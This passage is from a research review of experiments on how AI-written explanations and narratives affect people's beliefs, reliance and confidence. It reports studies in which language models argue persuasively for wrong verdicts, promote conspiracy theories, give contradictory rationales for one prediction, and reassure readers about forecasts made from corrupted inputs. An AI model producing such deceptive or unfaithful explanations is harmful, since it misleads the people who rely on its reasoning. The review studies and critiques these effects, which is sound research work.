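An explanation may also teach the reader something false. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) asked 160 people to identify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Each person was in one of four groups of 40 and, after a pretest, classified 12 photographs. The AI's answer was always correct, but one group read incorrect reasons for it. GPT-4o wrote these reasons to mention things visible in the photograph but describe the features of another style, so people would not discover the errors by looking at the building. Participants could reopen a correct description of each style at any time.

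Everyone then classified six more buildings without help and described the three styles in their own words. An LLM scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human markers.

| Group | Accuracy with help | Accuracy afterwards, unaided | Score for descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer alone | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
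| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

People who had read incorrect explanations gave the worst descriptions. They scored significantly lower than people who had seen only the AI's answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple tests), but not significantly lower than people who had read correct explanations (p = 0.104) or had no AI at all (p = 0.241). The evidence that incorrect explanations harmed people's reasoning therefore rests on one of three comparisons, and that result was only just significant. Correct explanations did not produce better descriptions than the AI's answers alone.

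Spitzer and colleagues also conclude that incorrect explanations damaged people's ability to do the task on their own, but their figures do not support this. Unaided accuracy was nearly the same after incorrect explanations as after the AI's answers alone, and people in the incorrect-explanation group had improved by 11 points since the pretest. Accuracy dropped when the AI's help ended, but by almost the same amount in both groups (13.1 and 12.9 points more than in the group without AI). Losing the AI's correct answers is enough to explain the drop.

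Since the AI was always right, every error people made with its help was a failure to follow it. They followed it less when its reasons were incorrect than when they were correct (p = 0.021), so at least some of them paid attention to the content of the reasons.

### Placebo explanations

Other research suggests that people often do not consider the content of an explanation. Langer, Blank and Chanowitz introduced placebo explanations in 1978 in a study of small favours. Someone who asks to go first at a photocopier "because I have to make copies" offers a reason in form only, since everybody in the queue has to make copies. According to the summary in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), people accepted less informative excuses when the inconvenience was small. Langer and colleagues proposed that people notice whether a reason is given, but weigh its content only when something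 prompts them to.

In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), the same three researchers had people solve puzzles with an AI agent. Some people received explanations from the AI that they could act on, some received placebo explanations, and others received none. People with real explanations scored significantly higher on the puzzles than people with placebos, but the two groups did not differ significantly in satisfaction. The researchers attributed the placebo group's good start in practice to the confidence that the text gave them.

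Shymanski, Brue and Sen infer that people are satisfied with any coherent text that seems relevant. But placebo explanations were also not significantly more satisfying than no explanation, so the questionnaire may instead have been too coarse to detect real differences. Either way, satisfaction is a poor guide to usefulness. The puzzle scores also favour explanations, because content that told people what to do helped them do it.

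### Five experiments with LLMs as readers

In May 2026, Lukassen and colleagues applied the placebo control to attribution narratives, using LLMs in place of lay readers. A conventional model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from the previous seven weeks, the time of year and public holidays. For each of 60 weeks, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a narrative of up to six bullet points. The same two LLMs then acted as readers with little background in statistics and made 2,730 judgments in five experiments. In each comparison below, the readers had the SHAP values whether or not they also had a narrative.

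| Task | Right without narrative | Right with narrative |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, with a placebo group (45.8% right) | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new week's error after five worked examples, with or without narratives | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Spot forecasts made from corrupted inputs | 30.0% | 15.0% |

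None of the differences in the first four rows is significant, but this does not establish that narratives were useless. Lukassen and colleagues set a range of effects small enough to treat as zero, and would call two conditions equivalent only if 95% of the estimated probability fell inside that range. Less than half did in each of these experiments. For the worked examples, the estimates range from a moderate decrease to more than a fourfold increase in the odds of a right answer.

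Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that the mere presence of a narrative inflates confidence, but their tests support a weaker claim. In the first experiment, average confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 with only the inputs and the forecast to 3.81 when readers also had the SHAP values and figures for the model's past accuracy. Adding the narrative raised it only to 3.92, an increase that was not significant (p = 0.62).

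The placebo experiment is closer to what they claim. Each placebo was a narrative written for a different week. Real narratives raised average confidence significantly, from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = 0.002). Placebos raised it to 3.90, which was just short of significance (p = 0.051). Real and placebo narratives did not differ significantly (p = 0.12), but that does not prove they worked equally well. The two simulated readers also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with real narratives and only to 3.71 with placebos, while GPT-4o's stayed at 4.00 with real narratives and rose to 4.09 with placebos. In the next two experiments, narratives did not significantly change confidence.

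The placebo also had some relevant content. The writer had instructions to explain how much confidence readers could place in the forecast, and the model's general accuracy was the same every week. The sample narrative ends with the statement that readers can "reasonably trust the prediction", although that week's forecast was almost 16% off. If other narratives contain a similar line, swapping them between weeks leaves the reassurance in place, and that reassurance may have made readers more confident.

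The evidence on corrupted inputs is much stronger. Lukassen and colleagues replaced the household's recent consumption with figures that were wrong for the season, very low in cold months and very high in warm ones, and ran the forecasting model again. Readers then judged whether each forecast was reliable. They flagged 30% of the corrupted cases without a narrative but only 15% with one, while their acceptance of normal cases rose from 95.0% to 98.3%. Narratives therefore made readers more likely to accept both kinds of forecast, especially the corrupted ones. The gap between acceptance of normal and corrupted cases, which corresponds to discernment, shrank from 25 percentage points to 13.

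Most of the fall came from DeepSeek-R1, which flagged 55% of the corrupted cases without narratives and 29% with them. GPT-4o flagged only 5% without narratives and about 1% with them. The task also tested detection of strange inputs rather than wrong forecasts, because it counted every uncorrupted week as reliable, even though errors in those weeks reached 80%.

These narratives could cause harm even when they reported the table of SHAP values accurately, because they described a forecast that made no sense as if it were normal. Lukassen and colleagues suggest showing readers a separate warning before the narrative when inputs lie far from the data the model learned from.

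### What LLM readers can show about people

The 2,730 judgments come from two LLMs and 60 weeks. More judgments from the same two LLMs would make the averages more precise but would not be evidence about other readers, human or artificial. Both LLMs had also written the narratives they read.

An LLM reads a table of SHAP values as easily as it reads prose, so a narrative that restates the table can hardly help it. But only a third of lay respondents in the loan survey could pick the right summary from a SHAP plot, and narratives gave them information they could not get from the plot. The lack of a clear gain among LLM readers is therefore not evidence against the gains that Martens and colleagues found among people.

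The simulatability study gave LLMs the same kind of guessing task as its 28 volunteers. An LLM's guesses matched the volunteers' only about 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Explanations raised accuracy by about 30 points for a weaker LLM and 15 for a stronger one, against 2 points for people. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the LLMs worked through more material and could decline to guess, but they suggest that an LLM benefits more from an explanation than a person does. Confidence, however, rose more among people. The volunteers' confidence rose by more than a full point, while real narratives raised that of the LLM readers in the placebo experiment by 0.14.

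LLM readers are more useful for finding out what a text contains. If an LLM predicts a model's outputs better after reading an explanation, the explanation contains usable information, whether or not a person would use it. Researchers can also use LLM readers to search easily for dangerous cases, such as the corrupted inputs, before recruiting participants.

Lukassen and colleagues suspect that narratives would mislead people even more, since people are more easily swayed by fluent prose, and they call for studies with human readers. With the corrupted inputs, narratives could mislead people either more or less. The household averaged about 177 kilowatt-hours a week, but the corrupted winter records showed around 50 or less for recent weeks. Someone who pays a heating bill might find such low use strange in January, regardless of the narrative.

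## Experiments on belief and confidence

Experiments with human readers show that AI-written reasons can change what people believe, but the change does not reliably follow the truth.

### Reasons for true and false headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 people to each rate 20 news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). After each rating, people saw an AI's verdict on the headline, which was sometimes wrong, and could revise their answer. One randomly chosen group saw only the verdicts, for comparison, while the other also saw reasons for them.

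GPT-3, an early LLM, wrote the reasons by completing either "This is TRUE because" or "This is FALSE because". The researchers ranked the results by software, checked their facts and logic by hand, and kept one honest and one deceptive explanation for each of 28 headlines. "Deceptive" means only that the text argued for the wrong verdict. The regression in the article's supplement implies these average ratings:

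| Headline and verdict | Verdict alone | Verdict with reasons | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, AI says false | 1.68 | 1.61 | −0.07 |
| True headline, AI says true | 3.62 | 3.77 | +0.15 |
| False headline, AI says true | 2.39 | 2.64 | +0.25 |
| True headline, AI says false | 2.61 | 2.36 | −0.25 |

The reasons moved belief towards the AI's verdict in every row, and did so more when the verdict was wrong. Danry and colleagues report larger coefficients for the wrong verdicts, 0.32 and −0.72 (p = 0.009 and p = 0.0001), but these are interaction terms, which measure how the effect of the reasons differed between conditions. The actual change was a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The verdict itself had more influence than the reasons. Replacing a right verdict with a wrong one moved belief by 0.7 points for false headlines and 1.0 for true ones. Still, people who saw only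 wrong verdicts rated true headlines slightly above false ones, and adding wrong reasons was enough to reverse that order.

A parallel experiment on trivia, with 610 people, found no significant effect from giving reasons. Wrong verdicts without reasons led people to rate false statements at 3.48 and true ones at 2.43, perhaps because people knew too little about the topics to check the AI's answers.

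Danry and colleagues also conclude that deceptive explanations are more persuasive than honest ones, because people revised their ratings more after reading the deceptive ones. The difference was 0.29 points for one set of statements and 0.40 for another, though the article's text and its supplement label the sets differently. But people who already lean towards the truth have little room to revise their ratings when the AI agrees with them, so they would revise more after wrong feedback even if both kinds of explanation were equally persuasive. This may also be why the changes in the first two rows of the table are small.

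The researchers also classified the explanations by logical validity. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee the verdict. In an invented example, the AI calls the headline "City bans bicycles from its centre" true. The reason "because the council has voted to exclude bicycles, with immediate effect" is valid whether or not the vote took place. The reason "because accidents involving bicycles have risen" is invalid because a rise in accidents would not guarantee a ban. When the AI wrongly called a false headline true, average belief was 2.58 with valid reasons and 2.35 with invalid ones, and the interaction behind this difference was significant (p = 0.02). For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made almost no difference (2.48 against 2.46).

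Danry and colleagues take this as a sign that training in logic could protect people, but the evidence is weak. Each headline had only one deceptive explanation, so valid and invalid explanations came with different headlines, which may not have been equally believable. The regression table for this result also lists all 11,780 ratings, about half of which came from people who saw no reasons.

The experiment measured the effects of an AI arguing for a wrong verdict, not how often this happens, but LLMs readily do it on request. According to *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* (2024), LLMs told to explain incorrect answers made those answers look correct to both human and LLM evaluators, often by reframing the question or selecting favourable details.

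### Longer explanations and higher confidence

People can also misjudge an LLM when nobody is trying to mislead them. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read questions with an LLM's answer and explanation, then estimate the probability that the answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant judged 40 answers.

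The researchers compared these estimates with the LLM's internal confidence, the probability it assigned to its own answer, which participants never saw. To measure how well each distinguished right answers from wrong ones, they calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer had a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The LLMs' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, while the estimates of people who read the LLMs' ordinary explanations scored 59% or 60%. The internal confidence therefore contained information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey.

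People also overestimated the LLMs' accuracy. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions across different levels of internal confidence, so the LLMs answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. Someone used to better answers would guess too high. The overestimation does not affect the 59% or 60%, which depends only on the order of the ratings.

A second experiment, with 179 of the participants, varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version, the closest to a prediction alone, gave no reasons and only expressed a degree of confidence, as in "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". Short explanations made people more confident than no reasons did, and long ones made them more confident still. But people were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones,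 scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons. The statistical test moderately favoured no real difference between these scores.

The wording also had a strong effect on people's confidence in the answers, which fell with "I am not sure" and rose with "I am sure". To simulate an LLM whose wording reflects its internal confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

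However, the accuracy of people's own answers did not improve. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves, and they chose the LLM's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the LLM was right on 39% of those questions. Even people who can better judge how likely the LLM is to be right may not find the correct answer among the three other options when it is wrong.

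Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why LLMs write confident explanations. Developers train them on human preferences, and people prefer long, detailed text. An LLM that has given an answer may also tend to continue with text that best fits that answer, which makes the explanation assertive regardless of how uncertain the LLM is.

### Fewer people say "I don't know"

AI advice can also affect whether people answer at all. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an LLM, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose questions that this LLM almost always got wrong, although newer LLMs often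 got most of them right.

When no money was at stake, people without AI declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions, depending on the experiment, while people with AI declined 1% to 6%. People with AI had an accuracy of 9.2%, compared with 27.5% for those without it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, average confidence was 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without.

In the later experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. These participants asked for advice less often and answered correctly more often, but they still rarely declined. In the final experiment, the advice appeared automatically. With money at stake, people who saw it declined 7% of the questions and got 14% right, while people without it declined 39% and got 27% right. These rates imply an average loss of about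 6.5 cents a question with AI advice and less than one cent without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that such deference cannot be sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong. But a person who does not know that the questions were selected to defeat the AI may reasonably expect its answer to be better than a guess. Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right exceeds 50%. People with AI and money at stake put their confidence at 74 out of 100, so they were right to answer given that confidence, though the confidence itself was too high.

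The experiments compared AI advice with no advice. They did not compare advice with reasons to advice without them, so they do not show what an explanation adds. They also do not show whether advice would reduce "I don't know" answers as much if the AI were usually right.

### Debates and conspiracy theories

Research on persuasion tests a more active use of LLMs, often in conversation. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants came to agree more with their opponent were 81% higher than when they debated a person who lacked it (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, but this difference was not significant. The article originally reported that the information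 made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) withdrew this claim because a calculation error had put the p-value at 0.04 instead of 0.07.

Across studies, LLMs persuade about as well as people. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of LLMs (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09). Results varied considerably between studies, and one analysis suggested that LLMs do better in conversation than with a single message. That would matter for narrative explanations, which are usually single messages, but the finding is uncertain because the analysis estimated five effects from only 12 data points.

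In the best-known case of belief moving towards the truth, Costello's team reported in 2024 that conversations with an LLM reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* that this happens even when people think the LLM is human.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, found that LLMs can also talk people into conspiracy beliefs. Debunking still produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction could undo the effect of promoting a conspiracy. But the researchers conclude that people are not inherently less susceptible to an AI that misleads than to one that informs. Instructing the LLM to give only accurate information greatly reduced its power to promote conspiracies.

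### Fluent text as a cue to credibility

The main psychological account of these effects comes from the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. As Hölbling and colleagues summarise it, people can process a message by a central route, examining the arguments, or by a peripheral route, relying on cues such as the credibility of the source. People are more likely to take the central route when the subject matters to them and they know enough to follow the arguments.

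Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations raised confidence without improving judgement. They interpret this to mean that people who do not examine an AI's reasons take fluent, detailed text as a sign that the answer is right. That tendency would also explain why a placebo explanation might reassure people.

If explanations persuade through their fluency, sound and unsound reasons that are equally long and fluent should be about equally convincing to readers who do not examine them. Finding that only the sound reasons swayed such readers would contradict this account. The effect of validity on false headlines is weak evidence against the account. The account also predicts that fluency should matter less to people who think harder. Marcoccia and colleagues' results with payments fit this prediction, because people followed wrong advice less when mistakes cost money. The headline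 experiment fits less well. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were not significantly better at resisting wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. But the test had only three questions, so it may have been too crude to detect a difference.

The conspiracy research is stronger evidence that fluency isn't the whole explanation. An LLM restricted to accurate information lost most of its power to promote conspiracies, though it presumably wrote as fluently as before. The content of its arguments must have mattered, unless the restriction also made it argue less forcefully. LLMs' ability to reduce conspiracy beliefs also doesn't depend on people deferring to a machine. Boissin and colleagues found the same effect when people thought the LLM was human, and Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*,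 conclude that chatbots reduce such beliefs despite being perceived as AI, not because of it.

Both routes probably operate, depending on the situation. A person defending a belief has good reason to examine the arguments against it, but a paid participant judging an answer about colliding carts may lack both the motivation and the knowledge of physics to examine an explanation closely. A valid argument from false premises can also convince a careful reader who cannot check the premises.

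### When a change of belief is a benefit

People act on their beliefs, and Marusich and colleagues tested whether more persuasive wording also changes decisions. Like the effect of greater reliance, the effect of a change of belief depends first on how often the AI is right. In the headline experiment, reasons moved belief towards the truth by an average of 0.11 points when the verdict was right, and away from it by 0.25 points when it was wrong. If the AI is right with probability p, and true and false headlines are equally common, then

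average movement towards the truth = 0.11p − 0.25(1 − p)

This is positive only if p is above about 0.69. The reasons would improve belief by 0.07 points on average if the AI was right 90% of the time, and worsen it by the same amount if the AI was right half the time. The estimates are too uncertain to use 69% as a threshold.

Changing a belief for sound reasons can be worthwhile even when the prediction turns out wrong, just as a lender can have good grounds for a loan that later defaults. If an explanation gives unsound reasons for a correct prediction, the reader ends up with a true belief about that case but may be misled about the next one.

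## A controlled comparison of predictions with and without narratives

A narrative can change someone's beliefs without changing their decisions. Marusich and colleagues measured decisions directly in the experiment that the pass-or-fail example comes from, published in May 2026. They recruited 320 people online. Half predicted whether a high-school student would pass a class. The other half predicted whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year, the researchers' inflation-adjusted version of a $50,000 threshold in data from 1994.

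For each task, four groups of 40 people saw the same predictions by GPT-4o. One group saw only the predictions. The other three also read narratives by GPT-4o, written under a different instruction for each group. The instruction was to "give an explanation" (neutral), to explain "using a persuasive style" (persuasive), or to explain "using a propaganda and logical fallacies style" (extreme).

Participants completed six practice cases and then 20 test cases, which the software drew at random from a pool of 46 so that each of the two answers was correct ten times. After each decision, they rated their confidence and then learned whether they had been right. Most real decisions don't come with such quick feedback. A bank employee, for example, may wait years to find out whether a borrower repays. The participants saw GPT-4o fail on roughly three cases in ten, and someone who has just seen the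 AI make a mistake may discount its next argument. Narratives could therefore have more influence on people who get no feedback.

### Three arguments for one prediction

GPT-4o predicted "Pass" for the 17-year-old student under all three instructions, but it handled the facts in the record differently each time.

| Fact in the record | Neutral narrative | Persuasive narrative | Extreme narrative |
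|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents finished high school | Not mentioned | "Despite having parents with only high school education" | "a family background that values education" |
| Moderate family relationships | "does not appear to be a hindrance" | Part of "a supportive environment" | "a stable support system" |
| 5–10 hours of study a week | "within a reasonable range" | "a reasonable amount of time" | "modest weekly study hours" |
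| Conclusion | "well-positioned to pass the class" | "a high likelihood of passing the class" | Doubting the student would be "a baseless attack" |

The parents' schooling is an obstacle in the persuasive narrative and an advantage in the extreme one. GPT-4o had the same record and gave the same answer both times, so at least one of the narratives is probably not a faithful account of how it reached that answer.

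The first narrative is "neutral" only in tone. It also supports the prediction, and gives no reason to think that the student might fail. One of the income narratives has the same slant. It concerns a 28-year-old executive who works only 28 hours a week, which counts against a high salary. The neutral text mentions the short hours, then adds that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. Explaining away the evidence against GPT-4o's answer gives readers little help in deciding when to doubt the model.

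### What the researchers predicted and what they found

Before the experiment, Marusich and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses, none of which was that narratives would help. They expected accuracy to be about the same with neutral narratives as with the prediction alone, and lower with more persuasive narratives.

| Outcome | Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Falls as persuasiveness rises | No significant difference between groups (F = 0.91, p = 0.44) |
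| Reliance | Rises with persuasiveness | Groups differed (F = 3.15, p = 0.03), but only the neutral group was significantly above prediction alone |
| Calibration | Worsens as persuasiveness rises | No clear effect |

The F statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation among people within them, and chance alone tends to produce values near 1.

People followed GPT-4o more often when they read a neutral narrative than when they saw only its prediction (p = 0.03). The reported test statistic implies a moderate difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. The persuasive group also followed GPT-4o more than the prediction-alone group did, but the difference was not quite significant (p < 0.09), and the increase tapered off in the extreme group. Stronger rhetoric therefore did not raise reliance beyond the level seen with neutral narratives.

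Persuasiveness may still affect decisions. The instruction for the extreme narratives was to use propaganda and fallacies, which made the arguments worse as well as more forceful. The extreme narrative about the executive opens with "Ladies and gentlemen" and compares her college degree to "a sword of triumph". Readers may have found this ridiculous, and Marusich and colleagues suggest that the extreme narratives may not have convinced people. They also acknowledge that the exaggerated language means they did not vary persuasiveness alone. They used two pieces of language software, rather than the judgement of readers, to check that the three sets of texts differed in persuasiveness. A better test would make the arguments stronger while keeping them honest.

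The non-significant difference in accuracy does not show that the groups were equally accurate. Over 20 decisions, luck alone often moves the score of someone who is 70% accurate by ten points in either direction, so a comparison between two groups of 80 people has a margin of error of at least about three points. In the earlier calculation, a six-point rise in reliance improved accuracy by only 2.4 points, a gain that an experiment of this size would detect roughly one time in three. The experiment would almost certainly have detected a gain of ten points. It did detect that people were more accurate on incomes than on students (F = 33.42, p < 0.001), as expected, since GPT-4o was also better at incomes. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect of narratives on accuracy, in either direction, but provide little evidence about a small one.

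People who were more confident were more often right, especially about incomes, and the type of explanation did not noticeably change this relationship. This is compatible with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that explanations make people more confident, because if a narrative added one point to everybody's confidence on every case, the relationship between confidence and accuracy would stay the same.

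### Reliance on wrong predictions

Marusich and colleagues ran exploratory analyses to investigate why greater reliance did not lead to greater accuracy. Because they had not planned these analyses in advance, the results can suggest explanations but not confirm them.

In every group, people followed GPT-4o's right predictions more often than its wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The gap was widest when people saw only the prediction. Narratives raised reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some groups more.

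This pattern would explain why accuracy did not visibly improve, but the evidence for it is thin. Marusich and colleagues describe it from the group averages and report no significance test. Each person also saw only about six wrong predictions, against 14 right ones, so the figures for wrong predictions are less reliable. Reliance also had more room to increase on the wrong predictions.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a two-step experiment where participants predicted whether university students would drop out. Some participants received the AI's answer with a text describing how much each input had contributed to it. Among those with no AI experience who saw these texts and disagreed with the AI, 76.7% switched to its answer when it was right and 73.3% switched when it was wrong. People with AI experience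 did better, switching 51.1% and 36.9% of the time. Spillner and colleagues report these figures without a statistical test, and they turned to this analysis only after their data proved unsuitable for their original questions.

### Who beat the AI?

Marusich and colleagues also counted the people who were more accurate than the predictions they saw. They made up 30.0% of the prediction-alone group, 31.2% of the neutral group, 22.5% of the persuasive group and 23.8% of the extreme group. The researchers read the lower figures as further evidence that persuasive text doesn't help, but note that the differences are not significant. When the four groups are combined into two, 49 of 160 people were more accurate than GPT-4o without persuasive wording, compared with 37 of 160 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time.

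The 30% is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who overrides a 70%-accurate AI on five of 20 cases chosen at random will beat it about 13% of the time. Two earlier experiments by overlapping teams left less room for luck, with longer tests and better models. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2020), people judged incomes or predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues, 2023), they judged incomes, students or credit risks.

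| Experiment | What people saw | AI accuracy | Decisions each | People who beat the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Prediction alone | 69% or 84% | 50 | 10 of 100 |
| Alufaisan and colleagues | Prediction and a rule | 69% or 84% | 50 | 4 of 100 |
| Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues | Prediction alone | 76% to 88% | 40 | 2 of 150 |
| Marusich and colleagues (2026) | Prediction alone | 67% to 76% | 20 | 24 of 80 |
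| Marusich and colleagues (2026) | Prediction and neutral narrative | 67% to 76% | 20 | 25 of 80 |

Results differ much more between experiments than between groups in the same experiment. How often people beat an AI seems to depend far more on the AI's accuracy and the number of decisions than on whether it gives reasons.

### Earlier aids and newer models

The 2020 experiment made the same comparison earlier, using rules instead of prose. Alufaisan and colleagues used anchor LIME, which finds a short if-then rule that determines the model's prediction whatever the other inputs are. They assigned 300 people to see no AI, a prediction alone, or a prediction with its rule. When predicting incomes, people were more accurate with the AI's prediction than without AI. Accuracy was higher still with the rule, but not significantly so (p = 0.28). When predicting reoffending, the three groups did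 not differ significantly in accuracy.

Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only predictions, they could have concluded that explanations improve decisions, because people with explanations judged incomes more accurately than people with no AI. They also found no sign that the rules increased reliance, although 34 of the 100 people who saw rules said afterwards that they had used the AI, compared with 21 of the 100 who saw only predictions. Neutral narratives raised reliance in the 2026 experiment, which may mean that prose is more convincing than a rule. But the two experiments used different AI systems, cases and recruitment platforms, so only a direct comparison could establish this.

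The 2026 experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it did not test whether GPT-4o's predictions helped, though this does not affect the comparison between predictions with and without narratives. Marusich and colleagues refer to their earlier work on this point. In the 2023 experiment, from which they took their cases, predictions clearly raised people's accuracy compared with working alone. But the model in that experiment was right on 82% of the student cases and 88% of the income cases, well above GPT-4o's accuracy, so the benefit may have been smaller in 2026.

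A human-only group would also help explain the result for narratives. If participants without AI would have been right on about 70% of the cases, roughly as often as GPT-4o, relying on it more should have barely changed their accuracy, and we would not need to assume that narratives harmed discernment. Such a narrow margin is realistic, since in 2020 people without AI were right on 63.7% of the reoffending cases, against 69% for the model.

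Marusich and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4o was out of date by the time they finished the experiment. They gave the same prompts to two later models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and compared the texts. The measures of sentiment and persuasive language differed in size between models, but they changed in much the same way from neutral to extreme. The researchers therefore do not expect newer models to produce a substantially different pattern of human decisions.

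That is a reasonable guess, but it is based on comparing texts, and nobody made a decision using the new ones. The measures also concern tone. A narrative would help readers if it sounded less certain, or gave visibly weaker reasons, when its prediction was likely to be wrong. A score for sentiment or persuasiveness averaged over all cases cannot show whether the newer models write this way. Extra reliance would also do more good with a more accurate model.

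### How long does a narrative take?

Marusich and colleagues found that response times differed between the groups (F = 3.00, p = 0.03), mainly because people were much slower with extreme narratives. Times also varied widely from person to person in both persuasive groups. This analysis was exploratory too, and the way the software measured time makes the results hard to interpret.

Timing began only once the whole narrative had appeared word by word, when the answer buttons also appeared. The pause before a word was zero three quarters of the time and 250 milliseconds otherwise. If the software drew a new pause for each word, the average pause was 62.5 milliseconds, so words appeared at 960 a minute, about four times as fast as people read. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an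 average of 238 words a minute, with most between 175 and 300.

The table applies these speeds to the three narratives about the student. The times are estimates, not measurements from the experiment.

| Narrative | Words | Time to appear, before the timer starts | Time to read every word | Range for most adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 189 | 12 seconds | 48 seconds | 38–65 seconds |
| Persuasive | 119 | 7 seconds | 30 seconds | 24–41 seconds |
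| Extreme | 180 | 11 seconds | 45 seconds | 36–62 seconds |

Brysbaert's average is for text written by people, but LLM prose seems to take about as long to read. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on eye-tracking data to predict reading times and applied it to 496 news articles and an LLM's rewrites of them. The model predicted 233 milliseconds a word for the rewrites, only slightly more than for the originals. At that rate, the neutral narrative would take 44 seconds to read.

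Someone who reads every word has therefore read only about a quarter of the text when the timer starts, and reads the rest while being timed. For someone who skims, most of the time added by the narrative can come before the timer starts, while they wait for the buttons. The reported response times omit this wait. They also favour the narrative groups because people in those groups could study the record before timing began, while the text was still appearing. With the prediction alone, timing began when the prediction appeared, so it could include time spent studying the record.

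By a rough estimate from these figures, the neutral narrative would add 12 to 48 seconds to each decision. Participants could not answer until the narrative had appeared, so even someone who then responded as quickly as a person given only the prediction would take about 12 seconds longer. The delay would be about 48 seconds for someone who read the whole text and saved no time elsewhere. Over 20 decisions, this adds up to between 4 and 16 minutes.

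Many participants were probably nearer the lower figure. Each person in the narrative groups saw 26 narratives, including practice. If these were as long on average as the three examples, reading them all would take nearly 18 minutes, not counting the instructions, records, decisions, confidence ratings and final questionnaires. Yet most participants finished everything within 20 minutes. Only a quarter of participants saw no narratives, so at least a third of those who saw them must have finished that quickly, and few of these can have read every word. Participants earned a flat $5, so they had no financial reason to take longer.

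Spillner and colleagues found more direct evidence of skimming. They hid an instruction in one explanation that told participants to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people shown it missed it, although all of them had passed an ordinary attention check. The test was harsh because the instruction appeared in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice. But across all cases, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice 44.8% of the time. They took about half as long when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed. Even though people often skimmed, text explanations quadrupled the time for the second decision, from about four seconds to 16 in the statistical model's reference case.

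The time that narrative explanations add can vary between samples of people who see the same material. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants rated charts that explain AI predictions, with or without an LLM's explanation of the chart. In a sample of 128 people, the median time per page rose from 21.4 seconds without the LLM's explanation to 22.7 seconds with it, which was not a significant increase. In a second sample of 63 people, the median time rose by between 80% and 158%, depending on the scenario. The timer also ran while people entered their ratings, so neither result measures reading time alone.

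In earlier experiments from 2020, Marusich's group found no significant difference in response times between people with no AI, a prediction, and a prediction with a rule (F = 2.13, p = 0.12). In 2023, a small chart of the model's uncertainty made no significant difference either (F = 1.97, p = 0.14). But a rule or a small chart adds little to read. The 2020 participants took 1.6 seconds longer on income records than on defendants' records, probably because the income records listed more facts. If a few extra facts slow people down measurably, 180 words of prose should slow them down much more, unless they skip most of it.

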